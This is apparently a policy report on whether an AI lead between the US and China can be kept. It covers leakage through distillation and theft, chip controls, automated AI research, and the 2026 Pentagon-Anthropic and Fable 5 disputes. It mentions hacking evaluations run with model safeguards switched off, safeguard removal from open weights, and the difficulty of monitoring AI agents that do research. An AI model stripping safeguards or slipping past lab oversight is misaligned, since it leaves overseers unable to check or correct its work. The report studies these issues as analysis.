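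AISI gave the models 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, and also tested them on simulated networks. One simulation requires a 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as the best closed models from February 2026. On the company network, it only matched a closed model from November 2025. AISI gives this longer lag less weight because it tested the models on few networks, none of which had active defenders.

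The real gap is probably larger than most of these figures. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public ones. *How far behind are open models* concludes that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, although poor hosting by outside companies may make open models look worse on private tests than they are. American labs also keep some of their best models unreleased, and Epoch can't score a model with too few public results.

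It is unclear whether the gap is closing. AISI's newer figure suggests that China is catching up, since AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for models released in the first nine months of 2025. CAISI found the gap widening, while an independent index from the company Artificial Analysis shows it holding steady. Epoch estimated a lag in general ability of three months from January 2023 to October 2025, slightly less than in 2026. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts the difference in performance at only about 3 percent, but a small difference in test scores can take months to close. These measurements don't show whether a lead in AI technology grows or shrinks by itself, and much depends on that in Sytsma's model of economic dominance.

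AISI also warned that its result can't be used to predict how soon open models will match the large jump in hacking ability that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. An early test came in July with Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found it significantly weaker at hacking than the newest closed models. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, report that it completed the 32-step attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. In a test on 41 recent flaws in browser software, Kimi K3 never ran code of its own choosing, the most serious outcome, while the best closed models did so about 20 times on average. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer wouldn't get that performance from them.

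Even a model that lags by half a year can do real damage. Epoch found that GLM-5.3 could create working attacks, for about $1,000 each, from Firefox security fixes that developers had published but not yet sent to users.

### How a lead leaks

Companies give away part of their lead whenever they announce a new model. Davidson gives the example of OpenAI's chart for o1, which suggests that rivals can save a lot of time just by learning that a method works. Publishing a model's parameters gives away much more, and Americans also benefit when Chinese companies do this. The Decoder reports that the American coding company Cursor built its own model on top of a Chinese one.

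Researchers also take knowledge with them when they change jobs. Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin, and Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, both returned to China from the United States. But Qian cites research showing that of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025. Chinese labs pay about an eighth as much and have fewer chips for experiments. On this evidence, staff moves have helped the United States more than China.

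A lab can also copy a competitor through distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese labs DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Ahmed (2026) writes in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that export controls and a crackdown on distillation may leave Chinese models as much as nine months behind. If that happens, it will suggest that copying was important, though it will be hard to tell how much of the slowdown came from the chip shortage.

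Theft is the hardest route to assess, because a successful thief may leave no trace. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing confidential files about the company's AI computing systems. There is little public evidence that anyone has stolen a frontier lab's finished model.

Some of what looks like leakage is independent progress. Qian notes that Chinese and American labs train their models mostly on the same internet text, most of it Western. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three leading frontier labs in the United States with dozens of strong developers in China. To keep its lead, the United States has to stay ahead of all of them, and if one catches up and publishes its model, the others can use it.

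Government ownership would do little to block most of these routes. Officials can already impose secrecy on a private lab, as they do on defense contractors, and no owner can prevent independent discovery. Distillation is possible because the lab sells its model's outputs to the public, and a state-owned lab that did the same would be just as exposed to it.

Keeping a model unreleased stops distillation, since rivals have no answers to copy, but it also gives up nearly all of the model's commercial value. A government that wants a weapon can accept this because only a few officials need to use the model, whereas economic growth requires millions of users, any of whom could pass on its answers. A state therefore has less reason to hide a model if AGI's strategic value comes from economic growth than if it comes from military power, even if the lead is valuable in both cases.

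### Chips and rented computing power

Computing hardware is much easier to withhold than a model, because rivals can't download it. The amount of hardware they have also limits what they can do with a model they already have. Suppose an AI agent that does one engineer's work needs its own chip. A country with ten million chips can then run ten million of these agents, while a country with one million chips can run only one million, even if both have the same open-weight model.

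Qian considers advanced chips and memory China's tightest constraint. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, and cheap power helps it run less efficient chips but can't make up for the lack of advanced ones. Large collections of raw data don't help much either, because labs increasingly improve models through post-training, which refines a model after it has learned from ordinary text. By one estimate, post-training used about 5 percent of OpenAI and Anthropic's computing in early 2024 and is projected to use 55 percent by late 2026.

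The United States bans the sale of its most advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies have been able to rent them in other countries. On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department issued rules to close this loophole, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Exporters need a license to send advanced American chips to any data center in the world that rents large amounts of computing power to companies based in China, Russia and some 20 other countries. The rules also cover intermediaries that train models on behalf of restricted companies, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power*. Data centers that already serve restricted companies have 90 days to get a license.

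The threshold equals about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That is enough to serve many customers but not to train a frontier model in a reasonable time. At 40 percent of their top speed, 750 H100s would take about seven and a half months to do the computation that Epoch estimates went into Kimi K2.5, a leading Chinese model from January 2026. They would take about seven years to match Epoch's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, though Epoch calls that estimate speculative.

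Enforcement has been a weakness of the controls. Investigators suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Mint's *Nvidia chip row* describes allegations that smugglers sent $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia-powered servers to China. According to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole*, some of Nvidia's most advanced chips turned up in a data center used by state-owned China Telecom. In response, the November rules make chip exporters and foreign data centers check who ultimately owns their customers. They also require licenses for many chip shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

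The US government already decides where Nvidia may sell its chips, so it doesn't need to own the company to control exports. Government ownership wouldn't stop a buyer in Malaysia from passing the chips on to China. Hiring more inspectors would probably help more than ownership would. Export controls also give China a strong reason to make its own chips, just as the blocked sale of a Control Data supercomputer encouraged France to build its own computer industry.

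Chip controls would protect an economic lead in AI better than a military one. Spreading AI through China's economy would take an enormous amount of computing power, so a chip shortage would slow it for years. A few Chinese specialists attacking a foreign network would need far less, so the controls would do little to stop them.

### Access that a government can cut off

Most customers use a closed model only through the developer's servers, so a government with authority over the developer can cut them off almost at once. In June 2026 a US export directive led Anthropic to withdraw two models worldwide, and businesses in allied countries lost access without warning. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that for most countries, access to frontier AI is now a privilege that the producing state can revoke. They cite an estimate that two countries control about 90 percent of the computing power behind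 frontier models.

Hosted access is thus the easiest part of AI to withhold, and the government can withhold it without owning the lab. But the Cairo Review predicts that cutting off access will make Chinese open-weight models more attractive, because foreign governments and companies can run them without worrying that Washington will interfere. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that smaller countries keep open-weight models as a backup, although they warn that this option is more politically exposed than people assume.

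Nobody, including the Chinese government, can withdraw an open-weight model in this way. AISI points out that once people have downloaded the parameters, they can remove the safeguards, make copies, and run the model where no one can monitor it. When a Chinese lab publishes a model, China gives up a way to pressure the model's foreign users, but those users also risk less by relying on it. Beijing could still restrict later versions, so a country that depended on regular improvements would still face some risk.

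Cheap open models also reduce the income a state could earn by owning a lab. In AISI's tests, one attempt at the 32-step attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's model was weaker, but a customer with an easy task may not need a better one, and an American lab can't charge that customer much more than the Chinese price. Williams (2026), in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, thinks the American bet on frontier models could be losing ground to this cheaper alternative.

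### What a few months are worth

If a lead lasts only four months, its value depends mostly on how fast the economy grows. Assuming continuous compounding, as in the earlier lag calculation, a country four months ahead has about 1 percent more output than its follower at a growth rate of 3 percent a year, but 2.7 times as much at 300 percent a year.

Under slow growth, adoption matters far more than a four-month lead. A hospital or factory may need several years to reorganize its work around AI. It loses little by starting with a model that is four months out of date, and it can switch to a better one later. A government could gain much more by shortening the reorganization by a year, but taking over a lab would not achieve that.

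Fast growth would make every month of the lead valuable. It would also make the delay from a takeover more harmful, so the government would still need to show that ownership would lengthen the lead by more than the disruption shortened it. The gap in ability would grow even if the lag in months stayed the same. If AI progress became three times as fast, a follower that remained four months behind would trail by three times as much progress. CFR thinks the gap may already be widening because American labs are using AI to develop their next models.

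The measured lag between models also doesn't show how far China's economy is behind. A chip shortage could leave China a year or more behind in using AI, even if its best model were only four months behind. Quick adoption could instead narrow the economic gap, since a country that uses a slightly older model well may gain more than one that uses a newer model poorly.

The military value of a four-month lead depends on how quickly it can be used. Defenders with early access to the best closed models can use them to find and fix flaws before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. An attacker with the same lead might break into networks and leave hidden ways back in. Four months is far too short to design and build a new generation of submarines or interceptors, so a short lead matters most in cyber conflict, unless AI also becomes able to build weapons very quickly.

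### China's choice: wide adoption and state steering

Chinese policy mostly emphasizes adoption. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published its "AI Plus" plan to spread AI through science, industry, consumer goods, public services and government. The plan aims for more than 70 percent adoption of AI agents, smart devices and similar products by 2027, and more than 90 percent by 2030. It also supports open-source development. It is unclear what would count as adoption. Qian also warns that Americans often mistake the ambitions in Chinese policy documents for achievements.

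Beijing combines this with a large public role in computing infrastructure. According to The Cairo Review, the agency that oversees China's centrally owned state companies is pushing them to invest in computing power, support AI Plus projects and cooperate on open-source AI. The Fifteenth Five-Year Plan (2026–2030) provides for government purchases of computing services, leasing of computing power, evaluation of models, and national monitoring and allocation of computing resources. This partly resembles postwar Britain, where the state owned the electricity supply but left factories private. In China, however, private companies also own large data centers, and officials have much more say over what the companies do with them.

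The labs remain largely private, and a 2025 law reaffirmed the importance of private companies to the Chinese economy. The state can gain influence over them without taking them over. In 2021, for instance, a state-backed company bought 1 percent of a key Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, TikTok's owner, and got the right to appoint one of its three directors. The Cairo Review compares this general approach to building an exoskeleton around the industry, but warns that too heavy a structure could slow the labs.

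China's example suggests that a government pursuing AI's economic value will not necessarily take a hands-off approach. It can encourage every industry to use AI while directing investment in computing power and setting standards for models. The example also suggests that a state can benefit from AI labs without owning them, since even China's government, which has great power over private companies, has so far preferred to steer them.

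However, China's policy is weak evidence about what economic motives alone would produce. The Communist Party also controls AI to prevent political dissent, and would probably do so even if AI added nothing to growth. Chinese labs may also publish models because they are behind. Publishing lets a lab with few chips win users without serving them all itself, and foreign customers may trust a model more if they can run it on their own machines. Alibaba already keeps some models closed, including Qwen 3.6 Plus, which customers can use only through its servers. If Chinese labs took the lead, they might have more to gain from charging for access, and Beijing might have more reason to restrict what they published.

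The Cairo Review lists five conditions under which Beijing might consider harsher measures. They are a lab that becomes indispensable but resists the state, a serious safety or political incident, a war or similar crisis, an American breakthrough that leaves China dependent on private companies with different priorities, and a loss of control over computing power, for example because labs rely on foreign data centers. None of them involves wanting the labs' profits. The list is an outside analyst's judgment, not Chinese policy, but it fits how Beijing has pursued economic growth from AI without seizing the labs. Even under these conditions, The Cairo Review expects tighter licensing and compulsory government access before any formal change of ownership. The November chip rules may make a loss of control over computing power less likely, because they make it harder for Chinese labs to rely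 on data centers abroad.

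## Automated AI research: where the two channels meet

The gap between American and Chinese models, currently a few months, would matter much more if AI did most of the work of improving AI. A lab with a slightly better model could do research faster and use the results to build an even better model. AI research consists largely of writing code, running experiments on computers and interpreting the results, so a model can do much of it inside a data center.

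### One asset with two uses

A lab that automated its own research would have a very large staff of AI agents. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (Foundation for American Innovation, February 2026) forecast that within a year or two each leading American lab's effective workforce would grow from a few thousand to hundreds of thousands, most of them AI agents. The lab could tell these agents to look for flaws in a foreign navy's software, or to design better chips and factory robots. A government would have reason to care about the lab whether it believed AGI's strategic value was military or economic, because the same model running on the same computers could do both kinds of work.

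An AI lab can be the first user of its own product, which weakens the comparison with electricity. The owner of a power station could do little with the power except sell it, and most of the gain came later, when factory owners rearranged their buildings around electric motors. An AI lab might gain a great deal from a new model before any hospital or factory had bought access to it, and rivals might not know the model existed.

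But the comparison still holds for robots and interceptors, which must be built before they can be used. Only a few military uses, mainly hacking, could be deployed as soon as they are developed.

### When progress would sustain itself

Some people use "recursive self-improvement" for any contribution AI makes to its own development, while others reserve it for accelerating growth or for development without people, according to METR (2026), an organization that measures what AI models can do. AI already contributes to its own development. The form that would change the balance between countries is self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps speeding up even if the lab hires nobody and buys no more chips.

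Better models speed up research, but each discovery leaves fewer easy ideas to find. Progress accelerates by itself only if the first effect is stronger than the second. Economists measure the second effect with the return to research, which is the number of times efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. Efficiency is higher when it takes less computing power to reach a given level of ability.

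Suppose AI has replaced all human researchers, and doubling efficiency lets a lab run twice as many artificial ones on the same chips. Each doubling of efficiency then comes sooner than the last if the return to research (the number of times efficiency doubles when research effort doubles) is above 1, and takes longer if it is below 1. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson reviewed the evidence in a 2025 report for Forethought. Their best data came from image recognition, where the return was about 1.4. They thought the return for today's AI was probably above 1 too, but could easily be lower.

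AI hasn't replaced human researchers, so the more urgent question is how much each improvement in a model helps them. Tom Cunningham of METR and eight other economists tried to answer it in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They measure ability in points on Epoch AI's index of general ability. Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration multiplies three quantities:

Return to research × research gained per index point × index points gained from efficiency > 1

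They set the return to research at 1, because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They put the last quantity at 6.5, so doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. With a return of 1, each doubling of efficiency takes twice as much research as the one before. The extra 4.5 points must therefore double the lab's research effort just to keep progress steady, or raise it by about 15 percent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so to keep progress steady, that upgrade alone would have had to raise Anthropic's research effort by about 15 percent.

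The actual gain has probably been smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, it was unclear whether AI made engineers any faster. In a survey published in April 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it appears to be getting stronger.

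That conclusion is sensitive to the inputs. One estimate they list has efficiency growing tenfold each year instead of threefold. All else equal, that would raise the return to research to about 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7 percent, below the 9 percent gain. But the fourfold figure behind that gain is very likely too high. In METR's own survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and even a twofold gain would be only about 4 percent per point. The loop is therefore probably still too weak, though an average over more than a year can hide a much stronger effect from the newest models.

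A lab might also pass the threshold without anyone noticing. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) expresses a similar condition as a reproduction number, which can be above 1 well before growth looks dramatic, as with a disease that has infected only a few people. Rapid progress can have other causes, such as buying more chips. A government that watched only test scores might therefore react too late, or react to an acceleration that was about to end.

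### The case for broad automation

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett think this attention to research is mistaken. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, they note that American labor productivity grew by about 1.9 percent a year between 1988 and 2022, and they attribute only about 0.4 percentage points of that to research and development. About half of the growth came from giving workers more equipment and buildings, and much of the rest came from sources such as better management and learning on the job. The United States also spends about 20 times as much on labor overall as on research labor. Erdil and Barnett conclude that if AI could do any job, most of its economic value would come from ordinary work.

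Erdil and Barnett also doubt that AI will automate science first. They looked at 14 tasks that an occupational survey lists for medical scientists and judged that abstract reasoning was enough for only six, and for only one of the five most important. The others involve work such as preparing tissue samples, operating microscopes and directing long studies. An AI system that could do all these tasks could also do most other jobs, so they expect several disruptive waves of automation before AI takes over research. If they are right, a government would have plenty of warning, and it would gain more from helping businesses adopt AI than from controlling the labs.

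This argument is persuasive for medicine but weaker for AI research, which needs no tissue samples. AI researchers test their ideas on computer clusters. In 2024, only about 10 percent of the computing power that OpenAI used for research and development went into final training runs, and nearly all the rest went into experiments. If a lab had a million artificial researchers, most of them might have to wait for chips to run their experiments.

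How much this would slow the lab depends on how far good ideas can replace experiments. Erdil and Barnett use an estimate of how easily American manufacturers replace workers with machines. If ideas could replace experiments no more easily than that, an acceleration driven by software alone would end before efficiency improved tenfold. They acknowledge that nobody has a good estimate for AI, and two of Cunningham's co-authors got inconclusive results when they tried to produce one.

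Some discoveries may also be useless without more chips. There is evidence that algorithms have improved about 2.5-fold a year for large training runs but only 1.5-fold for small ones. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme model in which a system's ability equals its computing power multiplied by the smaller of its algorithmic efficiency and its computing power. If computing power is fixed at 10, raising efficiency from 5 to 10 doubles ability from 50 to 100, but raising it to 1,000 adds nothing more. The real limit is probably less strict, but a lab that automated its research might still have to wait for new data centers.

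Even if Erdil and Barnett are right about where most of AI's economic value will come from, little about weapons follows from their argument. The Manhattan Project was a small part of the American wartime economy, and its strategic importance did not depend on its share of output. A lab's research could likewise be strategically important to a government while adding very little to growth.

Progress could also be uneven. Cunningham and colleagues think it is more likely to accelerate first in "narrow" abilities, such as programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and the model can learn from millions of attempts. Skills that are harder to score, including most of what managers and nurses do, might improve at the old pace. Hacking is easy to check, since an attack on a test network either works or fails. This kind of acceleration would therefore support the military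 claim before the economic one, at least in cyberspace. It might spread to other work later, for example if the system found a way for models to learn from far fewer examples.

### What the labs reported in 2026

In September 2026 OpenAI said, based on its own measurements, that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

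Some of the most striking numbers measure how much the labs use AI, not how much they gain from it. OpenAI reported 3.1 days of agent work for each day of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this figure shows how much work people hand to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. An OpenAI chart that the software developer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog shows the typical researcher's spending on agents rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 a day in late August. Willison (2026) guesses that the steep rise in late July came when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, OpenAI was using the model heavily before its customers could.

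Anthropic's figures show that code output can rise much more than research speed. Its engineers were merging about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that, according to the company's August risk report, Claude wrote a large majority of its merged code, and research was significantly faster but probably not yet twice as fast. These findings are compatible because writing code is only part of the work. If engineers spent half their time writing code and AI made that half eight times faster, the whole job would go only about 1.8 times faster. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of the code has become the bottleneck.

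Humans may not always be the ones who review research and choose what to study, though. Anthropic compared its models with human researchers at deciding what to do next in a project. Models from 2025 did better half the time, and in April 2026 Mythos Preview did better 64 percent of the time. This was Anthropic's own test, and choosing a sensible next step is easier than choosing a good research program, but it is some evidence that a lack of judgment won't always hold AI back.

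Nearly all of this evidence comes from the companies. They may want to overstate the pace of automation to impress investors, or understate it to avoid alarming regulators, so it isn't clear which way their figures are biased.

### Oversight inside the lab

If much of a model's strategic value arises before its release, a government that waits for release will be late. A lab could take full part in the voluntary 30-day review that the June 2026 executive order created and still have used the model for months to build a successor, which it might never release.

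People at the labs have made related arguments for more oversight. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* that securing and monitoring AI systems would become much more important if they could build their own successors. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, hopes the industry will slow down voluntarily and wants mandatory safety rules.

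A government could start by requiring better information from labs. Cunningham and colleagues list figures that labs could feasibly publish, including how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending between people, data and computing, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. Data on computing power would be especially useful, because AI researchers need it to run. In July 2026 OpenAI said that the share of its research computing used for internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. An official who received that figure every month would have known about the growth long before it appeared in a product announcement.

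Reporting wouldn't be enough if a lab hid its progress or misjudged it. The government could station inspectors in the labs, as the Atomic Energy Commission did with its contractors, and let them test unreleased models and check how the labs used their chips. The inspectors would also need legal power to stop a training run. This would be a strong form of soft nationalization, but the labs would keep their owners, managers and customers.

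Security would need to change too. Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants a global halt to frontier AI, treat protecting a model's parameters and protecting algorithmic secrets as separate problems. A large model's parameters are an enormous file, so a lab can make them harder to steal by limiting how much data leaves its network, but a valuable research idea might fit in a short email. Automated research would produce many more such ideas, and a rival with enough chips could use a stolen one immediately.

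Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, compare a government race to build advanced AI with light regulation of private companies. They think a national project would make it easier to impose safeguards and keep dangerous models from spreading. But in their judgment, the risks of war and permanent authoritarian rule are high under a national project and medium under light regulation, while the risk of losing control of AI is high under both. The comparison leaves out a wide range of options in between. For example, a private lab with resident inspectors would get many of the safeguards and look less like a bid for dominance to China.

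A takeover would also delay research, and the same delay sets a lab back further as research accelerates. If efficiency triples every year, a four-month delay leaves a lab's algorithms about 1.4 times less efficient than they would have been. If automated research had made efficiency double every month, the same delay would leave them 16 times less efficient. In 2026 people still choose most of the research problems and check the results, so a government that drove away many of a lab's researchers would probably lose more than a few months.

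Once AI could do all the research, losing a lab's staff would no longer be an obstacle to a government takeover, and the lab would be at its most powerful. Governments have reason to decide in advance what they would do at that point, because they might have only weeks to act. This doesn't justify seizing a lab now, while its staff are still essential and competitors could overtake it. Inspectors would let a government delay deciding whether to seize a lab, as long as they could recognize when AI had become able to do all the research.

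They might not be able to. The inspectors would face the same problem as Anthropic's code reviewers, because a few dozen people can't read what hundreds of thousands of agents write. They would have to rely on AI to check the work, perhaps the lab's own models. State ownership wouldn't solve this, since government managers would have just as much to read.

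## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic and the restriction of Fable 5

In 2026 the US government twice used national security powers against Anthropic, an AI company whose models it also wanted to use. In February and March it blacklisted the company for refusing to allow two military uses of its Claude models. In June it restricted Anthropic's two most capable models so tightly that the company switched them off for every customer. Both times officials wanted authority over how people used a model or who could have it, and they did not try to take ownership of the company.

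### Anthropic's two limits

American defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of their dispute with Anthropic, which makes Claude. In it, Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts. From March 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, used a version called Claude Gov. The Pentagon's security agency cleared Anthropic for Top Secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

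Anthropic gave the military looser terms than it gave ordinary customers. By January 2026, its policy for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Both limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do and had no technical means of enforcing the limits.

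In fall 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform, and the Pentagon asked for the right to use it for any lawful purpose. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its other restrictions but kept those on autonomous warfare and domestic surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that lawmakers wrote surveillance law before AI changed what a government could learn about its citizens. On January 9 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI.

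The Pentagon's best argument was that a commander in the middle of a battle can't wait for a supplier to answer the phone. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, said Anthropic's leaders had told him at a December meeting that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to either limit. But Anthropic had offered the calls as a way to relax its limits, and Lin found no evidence that it had sought any other role in military operations.

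On February 24 Hegseth met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities." He called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon and the Pentagon's partners, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits.

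### What the Defense Production Act could compel

The Defense Production Act lets the president make companies accept defense orders and fill them first. The president can also use it to allocate scarce materials, services and facilities, pay companies to expand production, and demand information from them. President Biden relied on the Act when he imposed reporting duties on AI developers in 2023, as The Cairo Review notes. A company that willfully disobeys commits a crime, but the maximum fine is only $10,000. The people responsible can be imprisoned for up to a year.

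The original Act also allowed the president to requisition property. Congress let that power lapse in 1953, so a president couldn't use the Act to take ownership of an AI lab today.

Applying the Act to Claude would be contested because Hegseth wanted to change what the Pentagon could do with a product it already had, rather than get it sooner. When the Trump administration used the Act against General Motors in 2020, it wanted faster delivery of ventilators the company was already preparing to make. Under Commerce Department rules, a supplier can generally reject a priority order from a buyer that won't accept its regular terms of sale, or for an item it doesn't sell, unless the department directs otherwise. Anthropic could have argued that the two limits were regular terms and that it had never sold an unrestricted Claude.

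The government could reasonably have replied that the Act covers services as well as goods, and that Anthropic could have delivered the same model under a different agreement because the limits were purely contractual. If a supplier could defeat a priority order by writing a restriction into its contracts, the Act would be easy to escape.

That reply is weaker if the model itself refuses a task, because the Pentagon would then need Anthropic's researchers to train a different model. Ordering engineers to build something they think is unsafe goes well beyond giving one customer priority, and Anthropic would probably argue that the order also violated the company's freedom of speech. Hegseth didn't carry out the threat, so no court has ruled on these questions.

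Lin thought the two threats contradicted each other, since the Act would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security and the designation treated it as a danger. The threats are easier to reconcile than she suggests, because a supplier that might refuse an order is most dangerous to a customer that can't do without it. But Hegseth had just said that he had plenty of other suppliers, which makes the threats look more like bargaining.

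### The blacklisting

Amodei refused on February 26. The next day at 3:47 p.m., more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defense. He also said Anthropic would keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months.

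Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3. On the morning of March 4, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Two days earlier he had written the four-page memorandum that justified the designation, in which he called Anthropic's conduct hostile and the risk unacceptable.

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9, because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws and Congress had assigned challenges under them to different courts. The results so far conflict:

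| | California | Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law the Pentagon used | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Risk the law covers | An "adversary" might sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system | Someone might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" the product |
| Ruling | August 27: designation unlawful | September 25: designation lawful, by two votes to one |
| Latest position | Still in effect in late September | Rehearing request pending in late November |

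In California, Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing it. She also found that the government had denied the company a fair process and that the law gave Hegseth no power to order a general boycott, though she accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier. Anthropic estimated, and the government did not rebut, that the measures would have cut its revenue from defense contractors and other Pentagon-related customers by 50 to 100 percent if they had taken effect.

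The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, was more deferential from the start. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* contrasts Lin's preliminary ruling for Anthropic on March 26 with the D.C. Circuit's refusal in April to suspend the other designation. The D.C. Circuit weighed one company's financial loss against judges interfering in how the Pentagon got AI during a war.

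The appeals court's final decision depended on the meaning of "manipulate". The majority took it to mean "arrange, operate, or control", so Anthropic could be a risk without hostile intent, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Risk under this law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", the majority wrote, as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Because Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks, the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a future version would refuse work the contract allowed. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, replied that a contractor who openly enforces its restrictions isn't the kind of risk Congress had in mind, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as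 supply chain risk*.

The majority's fear is weak for a model already in use. Anthropic can't alter or shut down a model once it is running on the Pentagon's systems, and the model doesn't change by itself. The fear makes more sense for upgrades, because each one is a newly trained model that might refuse a task nobody had thought to test. But any lab's upgrades carry that risk, and in the California case the government conceded that Claude was no riskier technically than other AI models whose workings nobody fully understands. The risk therefore seems a better reason to test every supplier's models than to exclude one supplier.

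On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the majority's reading would cover every government contractor. The administration opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) writes that the full court will probably grant the request, because it has reversed decisions that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

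Meanwhile the Pentagon has been replacing Claude. In September, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) described a fast-tracked move to other companies' models. The move took time, and the military still used Claude to support operations in the Iran war after the talks failed, according to *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (Freedom Bunker, 2026). On November 20 Michael said that the Pentagon no longer used it for "war activities".

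### Eighteen days without Fable 5

The second confrontation came on June 12, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign person access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Mythos 5 was Anthropic's most capable model, and Fable 5 was the version it offered to the public. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. and covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including the company's own employees. Anthropic couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled both models for everyone.

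The order was an "is-informed" letter, in which the department privately tells one company that it needs a license for something other companies can still do without one. The department often sends such letters to chipmakers about sales to China. It didn't publish this one, and the legal website Just Security inferred that it rested on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* identifies the provision as one allowing temporary controls on emerging technologies.

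Under American export law, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country can count as an export, which is how the order reached Anthropic's own staff. The order unusually applied the law to access, even though someone who uses Fable 5 through Anthropic's servers receives only its answers, never a copy of the model. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a client note from the law firm Mayer Brown, calls it unprecedented to extend export controls to models and to access to them.

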